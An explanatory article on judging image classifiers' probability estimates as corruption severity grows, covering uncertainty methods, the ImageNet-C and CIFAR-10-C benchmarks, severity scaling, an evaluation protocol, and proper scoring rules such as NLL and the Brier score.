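# Judging the Predictive Uncertainty of Image Classifiers as Image Corruption Grows: Log-Likelihood, Brier Score and Changing Rankings

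## What a classifier's probabilities claim, and what changes when images are corrupted

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using images that people have already labeled. For a new image, the network outputs a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its prediction.

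A classifier's probabilities help people decide when to rely on its predictions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network gives no class a high probability, and a diagnosis network, which should pass doubtful patients to a doctor. But a network trained on sharp photographs will also encounter noisy, blurred and foggy ones, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that its probabilities remain informative on those images. The usual check is to corrupt labelled test images with increasing severity and score the probabilities at each level. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods to use this approach.

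### One image, ten classes

Take a photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The last layer of the network produces ten raw scores, the logits. Suppose the logit is 5 for cat, 4 for dog, 2 for frog and 0 for each of the other seven classes. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

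pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here the exponentials are 148.4 for cat, 54.6 for dog, 7.4 for frog and 1 for each of the other seven classes, which add up to 217.4. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of 0.68 for cat, 0.25 for dog, 0.03 for frog and a little under 0.005 for each remaining class.

These ten numbers, which sum to one, are the predictive distribution for the image, and the largest, 0.68, is the confidence. Accuracy is the share of images for which the top class is correct. It doesn't depend on how large the top probability is, so it would be the same if cat had 0.35 and dog 0.34.

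A confidence of 0.68 can be checked only across many images, because a single photograph either shows a cat or does not. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A stricter version requires this agreement for every class, so that among images given a probability of 0.25 for dog, a quarter are dogs.

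A network can be accurate but poorly calibrated, or well calibrated but inaccurate, as *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) points out. For example, a network that is right 60% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.6 is well calibrated despite its mediocre accuracy, while one that is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.99 is far more accurate but overconfident.

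Calibration also depends as much on the images as on the network. The observed frequencies are specific to a population of images, so a change of population can ruin a network's calibration even if its weights stay the same.

### When the images change

Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of a network's training data and that of the data it is later used on. It is common in practice. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides from laboratories with different staining protocols, and retinal photographs taken in other countries with other equipment.

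Covariate shift is a kind of dataset shift that is especially relevant to corruption. The joint distribution of images x and classes y factors into p(x), the distribution of images, and p(y|x), the probability of each class given the image. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition. Switching to a new scanner comes close to covariate shift. Moving to a hospital where the disease is more common also changes p(y|x), because the same ambiguous X-ray is now more likely to come from a sick patient.

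Corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C are examples of covariate shift. They take test images collected in the same way as the training images and apply a generic transformation, such as added noise, that does not change the subject of the picture. Each corrupted image keeps the label of its clean original. That label remains clear under light corruption, but heavy corruption may turn a cat and a dog into nearly the same brown smudge, and then even a perfect classifier could not justify a probability near one for either. There is still a true class to score against, but the best possible predictive distribution is flatter.

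Ovadia and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are all animals or vehicles. None of these classes is correct for a house number, but the softmax outputs still sum to one over them, so some class gets the highest probability. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score both compare the predictive distribution with the true class, so neither is defined for an image of an unknown class. For such images we can examine only the outputs themselves, using their confidence or their entropy, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes.

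The literature often uses "out-of-distribution" for both corrupted images of known classes and foreign inputs, so readers need to check which one a paper means. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), a software library for this kind of evaluation, treats performance on shifted data and detection of foreign inputs as separate abilities. Of these two kinds of input, only corrupted images of known classes can be scored with NLL or the Brier score.

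Accuracy is expected to fall under heavy noise, but Ovadia and colleagues would like uncertainty to rise as it does, so that a network that is well calibrated on clean images stays well calibrated on corrupted ones. Suppose a network is right on 95 of 100 clean images, with an average confidence of 0.95, and right on only 50 of 100 under heavy noise. Its average confidence should then fall to 0.50. (Matching on average is only the minimum, since calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at each level of confidence.) If confidence stays at 0.90 instead, the user gets no warning. An experimenter can see accuracy drop in a test, but in real use there are usually no labels, and the network's probabilities may be the only sign that something has gone wrong.

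### How the methods arrive at their probabilities

The baseline is the plain softmax network, which many papers call "vanilla". It is a single trained network that processes each image once, and its softmax outputs are used as the class probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, explain why these probabilities can mislead. Training produces a single function, which extrapolates far from the training data. Where one logit is far above the others, the softmax gives that class a probability close to one, even though no data support it.

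Temperature scaling leaves the trained network unchanged and divides all its logits by one number, the temperature T, so that the output becomes softmax(z/T). Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on a validation set of clean images held back from training. With T = 2, the probabilities for the cat photograph change from 0.68, 0.25 and 0.03 to 0.42, 0.25 and 0.09. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Fitting T takes a fraction of a second, and prediction takes no extra time. The same T is used for noisy photographs, although the method assumes that later images come from the same distribution as the validation set.

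The other methods all average predictions over more than one setting of the weights. Some uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that the image itself is ambiguous. There is also epistemic uncertainty, because the training data don't determine which weights are right, and settings that agree on familiar images may disagree on strange ones. Suppose five networks classify a corrupted image. Three give cat 0.90 and dog 0.05, and two give dog 0.90 and cat 0.05. Each network has a confidence of 0.90, but because they disagree, their average has a lower confidence, with 0.56 for cat and 0.39 for dog.

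Bayesian model averaging is the principled form of this idea. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over weights before any data, and combines it with the fit to the training data D to get the posterior p(w|D). The prediction averages over every setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

A maximum a posteriori (MAP) network uses only the single weight setting at which the posterior is highest. Ordinary training searches for such a point. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) notes that a Gaussian prior amounts to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Nobody can compute the integral over all weight settings exactly for a network of practical size. Most of the methods below approximate it with less computation, or can at least be interpreted as doing so.

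Dropout is a common training technique that sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero to prevent overfitting. Engineers normally switch it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same image through the network many times with different units set to zero, and average the results. This works on any network trained with dropout and needs no extra storage. Each sample requires a full pass through the network, but the passes can run in parallel.

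A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained on the whole training set from its own random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues average the members' predicted probabilities and recommend five members as a default. The computation needed for training and prediction grows in proportion to the number of members, as does the storage, but the members can train in parallel because they never interact.

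Stochastic variational inference (SVI) replaces each weight with a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and width. In Blundell and colleagues' version, each training step draws a set of weights from these distributions, measures the loss and adjusts the means and widths to balance fitting the data against staying close to the prior. Prediction averages over several draws. SVI doubles the number of parameters, and training can be awkward. For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues made only one layer in each block of the network variational and removed batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step, so their SVI network differs from the other networks they tested in design as well as method. Newer algorithms have reduced the computation needed for training. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) presents IVON, an optimiser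 that needs nearly the same amount of computation as Adam, a standard optimiser.

Last-layer dropout drops only the inputs to the final layer, and last-layer SVI puts distributions only on the final layer's weights. The earlier layers therefore run once per image, and only the small final layer needs repeating.

The table shows how much computation and storage a prediction needs, as Ovadia and colleagues calculate it. The computation or storage is m for the whole network and d for the last layer alone, and k is the number of passes, draws or ensemble members.

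| Method | Computation per image | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | m | m |
| Temperature scaling | m | m |
| Monte Carlo dropout | km | m |
| Deep ensemble | km | km |
| SVI | km | 2m |
| Last-layer dropout | m + (k − 1)d | m |
| Last-layer SVI | m + (k − 1)d | m + d |

The value of k differs between methods. On CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues used 128 samples for dropout and SVI but ten members for the ensemble. Dropout therefore needs about thirteen times as much computation per image as the ensemble, but a tenth of the storage.

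The last-layer Laplace approximation starts from a trained MAP network and treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on its weights, wide in directions where the training loss is flat and narrow where it curves sharply. The Hessian measures this curvature. It is a matrix of second derivatives whose size, as *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out, grows with the square of the number of weights. A network with 25 million weights has a Hessian with over 600 trillion entries, so the method fixes all earlier layers at their MAP values and applies the Gaussian only to the last layer. A last layer that connects 64 features to ten classes has 650 parameters, which gives a manageable 422,500 entries. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) found that the method took barely more time than a single network, while deep ensembles and variational inference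 took two to five times as long as a single network.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most computationally demanding of these methods, draws weights from the posterior itself by simulating a particle that slides over its surface. With enough computation the draws are exact, and averaging their predictions comes as close to true Bayesian model averaging as anyone has managed with modern networks. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips. A single draw can take tens of thousands of passes through the training set, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in 200. The 2021 paper does not propose the method for practical use. It is useful as a reference because researchers can study how a Bayesian network behaves when a poor approximation of the posterior is no longer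 the obvious explanation for its failures.

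## Building a graded corruption benchmark

The usual image sets with graded corruption are ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced both, which were made by running ordinary test images through image-processing code. Both were designed to measure accuracy, so some of their design choices should be reconsidered when the aim is to judge probabilities.

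### From a clean image to 75 corrupted ones

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a validation set of 50 images per class. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruption types to every validation image, each at five severity levels. That gives 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. CIFAR-10-C is built the same way from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and has 750,000 images.

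| Family | Corruption types and what they imitate |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (low light), shot (the discrete nature of light), impulse (bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion (a fast-moving camera), zoom (a camera rushing towards the object) |
| Weather | snow, frost (ice on the lens), fog, brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | contrast, elastic (small regions stretched or squeezed), pixelation (an enlarged low-resolution image), JPEG compression |

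Each type has one or more parameters that control its strength. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Gaussian noise adds a random number to each value, x′ = x + σz, where z comes from a standard normal distribution and a larger σ means stronger noise. A loss of contrast pulls each value towards the image's mean m:

x′ = m + a(x − m)

With m = 0.5 and a = 0.4, a dark pixel of 0.2 and a light one of 0.8 become 0.38 and 0.62. With a = 0.05 they become 0.485 and 0.515, about 8 steps apart on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. A severity level is a label for one such setting. Some corruption types also vary at a fixed level, such as fog, where the algorithm draws a new cloud for every image.

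Since the labels carry over from the clean images, an experimenter can follow a single photograph from level 0 to level 5.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. The step from level 0 to level 1 therefore includes a little compression as well as the named corruption. To separate the two, one can compress the clean images in the same way and use those as level 0.

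Hendrycks and Dietterich also included one extra type per family for validation: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation. Researchers can use these four to check a method without touching the 15 test types. Some papers, such as *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), average over all 19 types instead, so two averages labelled CIFAR-10-C may cover different images.

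### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich summarise performance with the top-1 error, the share of images for which the most probable class is wrong. Let E(f, s, c) be the error of network f on corruption type c at level s. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

with both sums running over levels 1 to 5. AlexNet is an influential network from 2012, much weaker than its successors. The division is there because types differ in difficulty: fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. Any other baseline would serve, they note, even one that is always wrong, in which case CE is just the average error. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, usually given as a percentage, so AlexNet itself has 100.

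A second measure looks at how much a network loses compared with its own error on clean images:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

In an invented example, AlexNet has an error of 44% on clean images and 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95% at the five levels of some corruption. A newer network has 24% on clean images and 35, 45, 60, 75 and 85% on corrupted ones. The sums over levels are 395 and 300, so the newer network's CE is 76%. Subtracting the clean error at each level leaves 175 for AlexNet and 180 for the newer network, which gives a relative CE of 103%. The newer network makes fewer errors on clean images and at every level, but corruption raises its error slightly more on average.

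ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, has a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains from AlexNet to ResNet under corruption came mostly from better overall accuracy, and that robustness itself had barely changed. Clean accuracy alone doesn't determine the ranking under corruption, though. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6%) but a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8).

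A network can improve its relative CE by getting worse on clean images. If the newer network in the example had a clean error of 34% instead of 24%, with the same errors under corruption, its relative CE would fall from 103% to 74%. Relative CE is therefore only useful alongside the clean error.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives more weight in the mCE to corruption types on which AlexNet made fewer errors. If AlexNet's average error is 50% on one type and 90% on another, a network that cuts its error by 9 points on each lowers its CE by 18 points on the first and 10 on the second.

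Both formulas use the predicted probabilities only to find the top class. Hendrycks and Dietterich also left these probabilities out of their separate measures of prediction stability, because networks differ in calibration. A study of uncertainty needs to measure that difference, so it can keep their images and replace the error with the NLL or the Brier score. Dividing by a reference network's score is still possible, but the denominator then depends on that network's calibration. If AlexNet were badly overconfident under fog, every other network would look good under fog.

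### What a severity level measures

Within one corruption type, a higher level means a stronger corruption, but the steps between levels are not equal, and a given level does not mean the same thing for every type.

The spacing is easiest to see in accuracy. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested a standard network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, a WideResNet, on all 75 sets of CIFAR-10-C. Its accuracy, averaged over the 15 types, was 86.9% at level 1 and then 81.3, 74.9, 67.6 and 56.5%. The step from level 4 to level 5 costs 11.2 points, twice as much as the step from level 1 to level 2. The spacing also depends on the network. A small transformer, the plain softmax baseline of Mahfoozi and colleagues, loses 17.8 points between level 1 and level 5, where the WideResNet loses 30.4. (Their average covers 19 types, which may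 account for some of the gap.)

The differences between types are much larger. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) gives figures for all 15 types of ImageNet-C at levels 3 and 5. The figures are for conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of classes instead of one. A class enters the set if its probability passes a threshold, which is chosen so that the sets for clean images contain the true class about 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of images whose set contains the true class, so it shows how often the true class keeps a reasonable probability under corruption. It differs from accuracy because the true class can pass the threshold without being the most probable class, or be the most probable and still miss the threshold.

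| Corruption type | Coverage, level 3 | Coverage, level 5 | Empty sets, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.841 | 0.746 | 0.103 |
| JPEG compression | 0.772 | 0.522 | 0.184 |
| Elastic | 0.706 | 0.264 | 0.164 |
| Contrast | 0.600 | 0.053 | 0.757 |
| Snow | 0.494 | 0.262 | 0.349 |
| Frost | 0.441 | 0.331 | 0.305 |
| Glass blur | 0.278 | 0.141 | 0.500 |

At level 5, coverage is 0.746 for brightness and 0.053 for contrast, so the same level can mean mild damage for one corruption type and near-total failure for another. The order of the types also changes with level. Contrast is the sixth mildest of the 15 at level 3 and the harshest at level 5, while frost gets only a little worse. Glass blur at level 3 does more damage than six of the types at level 5. A claim such as "the method holds up until level 4" is therefore ambiguous unless the corruption is specified.

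An empty set means that no class had enough probability to pass the threshold, which is at least some sign of trouble. Two corruptions with similar coverage can affect the network's probabilities quite differently. At level 5, coverage is 0.264 for elastic distortion and 0.262 for snow, but 35% of the snowy images get an empty set, against 16% of the distorted ones. Another 39% of the snowy images and 57% of the distorted ones get sets that contain only wrong classes.

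### Is level 5 too severe?

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a wide range of severity, and describe their corruptions as running from "negligible to pulverizing". The highest level is too severe for some purposes. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses ImageNet-C to test whether editing a network's internal representation of an image can remove the effect of a corruption. It leaves out level 5 because the damage often obscures the object. This makes sense because the edit is meant to recover the prediction that the clean image would have produced, which it can't do if the object is no longer visible.

 

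Scoring probabilities doesn't require this rule, because when an object is unrecognisable, both the NLL and the Brier score give a better score to a flat predictive distribution than to a confident wrong one. A natural reference point is the NLL from spreading the probability evenly over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which is ln 10, or about 2.30. The five methods that Mahfoozi and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10-C have average NLLs between 1.61 and 1.77 at level 5, so their outputs still contain useful information at that level.

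Low accuracy is also weak evidence that an object is no longer visible. Guha Majumdar and Saha's WideResNet did worst, of the 75 sets, on impulse noise at level 5, where it got 27.1% right. After an adjustment that used the noisy images without their labels, the same network got 67.0% right. The class was still visible in most of those images, but the network had failed to recognize it. Showing people a sample of the images is the way to find out whether level 5 is fair for a given corruption type.

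### Anchoring severity to a reference network

Since the level numbers aren't comparable, an experimenter can instead define severity by its effect on accuracy. The experimenter picks a reference network and, for each corruption type, adjusts the strength until the network's accuracy reaches a target, say 60%, then 45%, then 30%. In 2023, Press and colleagues proposed a scale anchored to accuracy. On such a scale, the reference network is equally accurate under fog and motion blur at the same level, and the experimenter can choose how evenly to space the levels.

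However, the scale holds only for the reference network. ResNet-50 makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet under brightness changes but 89% as many under glass blur. Even if the two corruptions had been adjusted to give AlexNet the same accuracy, ResNet-50 would probably still have made far fewer errors under brightness changes. A scale based on an old network becomes less accurate as networks improve, but replacing the reference network means new results can't be compared with earlier ones. The figures for snow and elastic distortion also suggest that corruptions matched for accuracy can still affect predicted probabilities differently.

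Scales based on parameters, by contrast, use fixed, public images, so results from 2019 and 2026 can refer to exactly the same files. It seems best to keep those files and add the anchor afterwards by running one well-known network on all 75 sets, publishing its accuracy on each, and plotting the scores of other methods against that accuracy as well as against the level number. This takes one extra evaluation. The corruption error is already a rough version of this, but because it adds up the levels before dividing, it corrects for differences between corruption types and not for the uneven spacing of levels.

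### Overlapping corruption types

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. Their benchmark instead gives each of its 15 corruption types the same weight. Seven of the 15 are noises or blurs, and if a network that resists one of them tends to resist the others, the average counts much the same ability several times.

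Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this. They define a network's robustness to a corruption as its accuracy on the corrupted test set divided by its accuracy on the clean one. For each pair of corruptions they compare three networks of the same design, one trained on clean images only and two that also train on one of the corruptions. Write G(a→b) for the gain in robustness to b that comes from training on a. The overlapping score is

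O(a, b) = max{0, ½ [G(a→b) / G(b→b) + G(b→a) / G(a→a)]}

The score for corruptions a and b is 1 when they are the same corruption and 0 when training on either one does not change robustness to the other. Suppose training on Gaussian noise raises robustness to shot noise by 0.30, while training on shot noise itself raises it by 0.40. Suppose also that training on shot noise raises robustness to Gaussian noise by 0.28, while training on Gaussian noise itself raises it by 0.40. The score is then ½ (0.75 + 0.70), or about 0.73.

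Laugros and colleagues computed overlap scores for every pair of ImageNet-C types on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, using two network designs, which gave very similar results. Corruptions that damage fine texture (the noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlap a good deal. To see whether this mattered, they split the 15 types into the eight that contribute most to the overlap (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They then looked at four published ResNet-50 networks made more robust by changes to their training. They also invented two corruptions that don't overlap with any ImageNet-C type. One paints over the border of the image, and the other paints a square somewhere inside it.

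| Network | CE, eight overlapping types | CE, other seven types | CE, painted border | CE, painted square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods improve more on the overlapping types. Which method wins can also depend on the weighting. ANT beats AugMix by 6 points on the eight overlapping types and loses to it by 3 on the other seven, so it comes out ahead in any weighted average that gives the overlapping types more than a third of the weight. The plain average over all 15 types gives them more than half. Outside the benchmark, three of the four methods do worse than the standard network on both painted corruptions.

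Averaging within each family first, and then over the four families, doesn't reduce the combined weight of noise and blur, which is 47% in the plain average and would be 50% in the family average. It is better to report the two groups separately, or to choose weights that reflect the images a system will receive. Laugros and colleagues used only error rates, so it remains open whether the same types overlap as strongly under the NLL or the Brier score.

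### A protocol for comparing probabilities

These problems suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to compare uncertainty methods under corruption.

1. Train and tune every method on clean images only. Tuning includes the temperature, the dropout rate, the width of a prior and the moment at which training stops. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do it to state so clearly.

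2. Keep close relatives of the test corruptions out of training and tuning as well. The rules of ImageNet-C allow other distortions in training, such as uniform noise. But noises overlap heavily, so a network that trains on uniform noise probably has a head start on three of the 15 types. The same caution applies to speckle noise and Gaussian blur, two of the four validation types.

The damage from tuning on test corruptions can be hard to spot at the level used for tuning. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 18 uncertainty methods on ImageNet. One task measured how often a method gave a corrupted image a higher uncertainty than a clean one. The Mahalanobis detector, which fits Gaussian distributions to a trained network's internal features and measures how far a new image lies from them, scored best at level 2. It was also the only method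 trained for this task on ImageNet-C corruptions, and that training used level 2. Ensembles overtook it at level 3. At levels 4 and 5 it fell below a plain softmax network, although every method's score had risen as the corrupted images became easier to tell from clean ones. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the detector failed to generalise beyond the level it had trained on. This explanation is likely but unproven, because they didn't test a version without that training.

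Their task was detection, but the same problem can affect predicted probabilities. A temperature chosen on level-2 images would flatten the probabilities by about the right amount for level 2, but would probably leave them too flat on clean images and too sharp at level 5.

3. Report every level, including level 0. Mahfoozi and colleagues do this for the accuracy, NLL and expected calibration error of five transformers on CIFAR-10-C. Two of them show what a single average can conceal. One is the plain softmax network. The other is SNGP, a single network with an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer, designed to be less certain about images far from the training data.

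| Severity level | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, SNGP | NLL, softmax | NLL, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.715 | 0.727 | 0.837 | 0.807 |
| 1 | 0.681 | 0.693 | 0.946 | 0.921 |
| 2 | 0.637 | 0.647 | 1.102 | 1.088 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.613 | 1.238 | 1.234 |
| 4 | 0.564 | 0.572 | 1.421 | 1.425 |
| 5 | 0.503 | 0.508 | 1.718 | 1.747 |

SNGP has the better NLL up to level 3 and the worse one at levels 4 and 5, although its accuracy is higher throughout. Averaged over levels 1 to 5, the two NLLs are 1.285 and 1.283, so a reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the methods behave alike and would have no reason to check for a change in ranking. The change is small compared with the variation between training runs (the 95% interval for SNGP at level 5 is ±0.060), so it may be due to chance.

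4. Decide how to combine the corruption types before looking at the results. Equal weights are fine as a default if the spread over types appears next to the mean. The choice matters more for the NLL than for the error rate. An error rate can't exceed 100%, but the NLL has no upper limit, so one type on which a network is confidently wrong can dominate the average over 15.

5. Train each method several times from different random seeds, and compare methods on the same images. For two networks A and B, compute the difference in score on every image, dᵢ = Aᵢ − Bᵢ, and then the mean and standard error of those differences. Pairing helps because the same images tend to be hard for both networks. Suppose the scores on 10,000 images have a standard deviation of 1.5 for each network and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.021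 for the difference in means, and pairing gives 0.007.

Corrupted copies of the same image are not independent, and neither are results at the five severity levels of one corruption, such as fog. CIFAR-10-C has 750,000 images but only 10,000 originals, so an estimate of the error should resample originals, with all their copies, rather than single files.

Guha Majumdar and Saha compared three adaptation methods with an unadapted network over the 75 sets. TENT raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average (95% interval 10.3 to 16.3), and BN-adapt raised it by 12.2 (9.4 to 15.1). Because these intervals overlap, Guha Majumdar and Saha don't regard the order of the methods as established. But most of the width of both intervals comes from differences between the 75 sets, which affect both methods alike. TENT's mean accuracy is higher than BN-adapt's at each of the five levels, by 0.5 to 1.9 points.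 An interval for the mean per-set difference between TENT and BN-adapt would test their order directly, and it would probably be much narrower.

6. List separately any method that adapts to the test images. Such methods use no labels, but they do see the corruption before they are scored on it, and the other methods don't.

BN-adapt is the simplest example. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals using averages from the training data, and BN-adapt replaces these with averages from the current batch of test images (200 in this study). TENT does the same, but also adjusts some of the network's weights after each batch to reduce the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 15 types.

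| Severity level | No adaptation | BN-adapt | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 90.37 | 90.87 |
| 2 | 81.34 | 88.33 | 89.12 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 86.50 | 87.55 |
| 4 | 67.64 | 83.38 | 84.79 |
| 5 | 56.49 | 79.56 | 81.42 |

At level 5, TENT's gain is 25 points. Ranking TENT with an ensemble that processes each image separately would confuse the quality of the method with the benefit of having a batch of similar images. In this experiment, every batch contained a single corruption type at a single level, and each method started afresh on each of the 75 sets. A camera in use may capture fog, glare and clean images within the same minute, and the gains might then be smaller.

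Each adaptation method lowered accuracy on six or seven of the 75 sets, mostly those with mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The third method, EATA, uses information from 4,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images to limit how far the weights can move. Because CIFAR-10-C consists of corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test images, it would be better to take those 4,000 images from the training set, even though EATA doesn't use their labels.

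Guha Majumdar and Saha recorded accuracy but not NLL or Brier score. This is a serious gap for TENT, which makes predictions more confident whether or not they are right.

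## Proper scoring rules, and why accuracy cannot judge uncertainty

Hendrycks and Dietterich built their corruption benchmarks to measure accuracy, which can't tell a user whether a network's probabilities are any good. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A measure of uncertainty must respond to the predicted probabilities.
2. It must not give a better result for probabilities that differ from the true ones.
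3. Accuracy depends only on which class comes top. It never prefers wrong probabilities to the true ones, but it can't tell them apart if the top class is the same.
4. Strictly proper scoring rules, such as the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score, do respond to the probabilities, and on average the true ones score better than any others.

The rule against rewarding wrong probabilities removes an incentive for human forecasters to misreport their beliefs. Networks have no such incentive, but the rule still matters for them because researchers choose temperatures, dropout rates and whole methods by their scores. If a score improves as the probabilities move away from the truth, researchers who rely on it will choose settings and methods that make the probabilities worse.

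### What makes a score proper

A scoring rule takes a predictive distribution p and the class y that turns out to be correct, and returns a penalty S(p, y). If the true probabilities of the classes are q, the expected penalty for predicting p is

S(p, q) = Σₖ qₖ S(p, k)

The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no prediction p scores better on average than the true probabilities q. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007) gives the standard account of the theory, but treats scores as rewards, which reverses the inequality.

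The logarithmic score is S(p, y) = −ln p_y, and the NLL is its average over images. The proof that it is strictly proper uses the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the classes with qₖ > 0,

S(p, q) − S(q, q) = −Σₖ qₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ) ≥ −Σₖ qₖ(pₖ/qₖ − 1) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ ≥ 0

The difference is zero only if pₖ/qₖ = 1 for each of these classes, and then p = q. This result is Gibbs' inequality. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far p is from q.

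The Brier score is S(p, y) = Σₖ (pₖ − δₖ)², where δₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Multiplying out gives Σₖ pₖ² − 2p_y + 1. To get the expected penalty, average over q and complete the square:

S(p, q) = Σₖ pₖ² − 2Σₖ pₖqₖ + 1 = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)² + 1 − Σₖ qₖ²

Only the first sum on the right depends on the prediction, and it is zero exactly when p = q.

Suppose the true probabilities for an image are 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for frog. Predicting them gives an expected logarithmic score of 0.898 and an expected Brier score of 0.540. An exaggerated forecast of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 gives 1.003 and 0.605, which are both worse (higher). The exaggerated forecast can still score better on a single image. If the image shows a cat, that forecast has a logarithmic score of 0.22, against 0.51 for the true probabilities. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the true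 class, but it can still be proper because, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out, propriety concerns averages over a population.

A simpler score would be the probability a network gives to the true class. Gneiting and Raftery show that this linear score is not proper. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a forecaster who states p for the likelier class earns 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p on average, which is highest at p = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) tests the consequences by simulating five forecasters, one of whom is better than the rest by design. Two strictly proper scores rank that forecaster first, but the linear score ranks another, called Pessimistic Penny, first.

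Rescaling a proper score can make it improper. Weather forecasters often report a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, the gain from misreporting shrinks towards zero as the number of independent forecasts grows, so it should hardly matter on 10,000 test images. Still, anyone who divides by a reference network's score should publish the raw score too.

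### Two classifiers with equal accuracy

Accuracy is a scoring rule if we write it as a penalty of 1 when the forecast's top class is wrong and 0 when it is right. The expected penalty is one minus the true probability of the top class. This is lowest when the top class is truly the most probable one, so the rule is proper. But all forecasts with the same top class get the same expected penalty, so the rule is not strictly proper.

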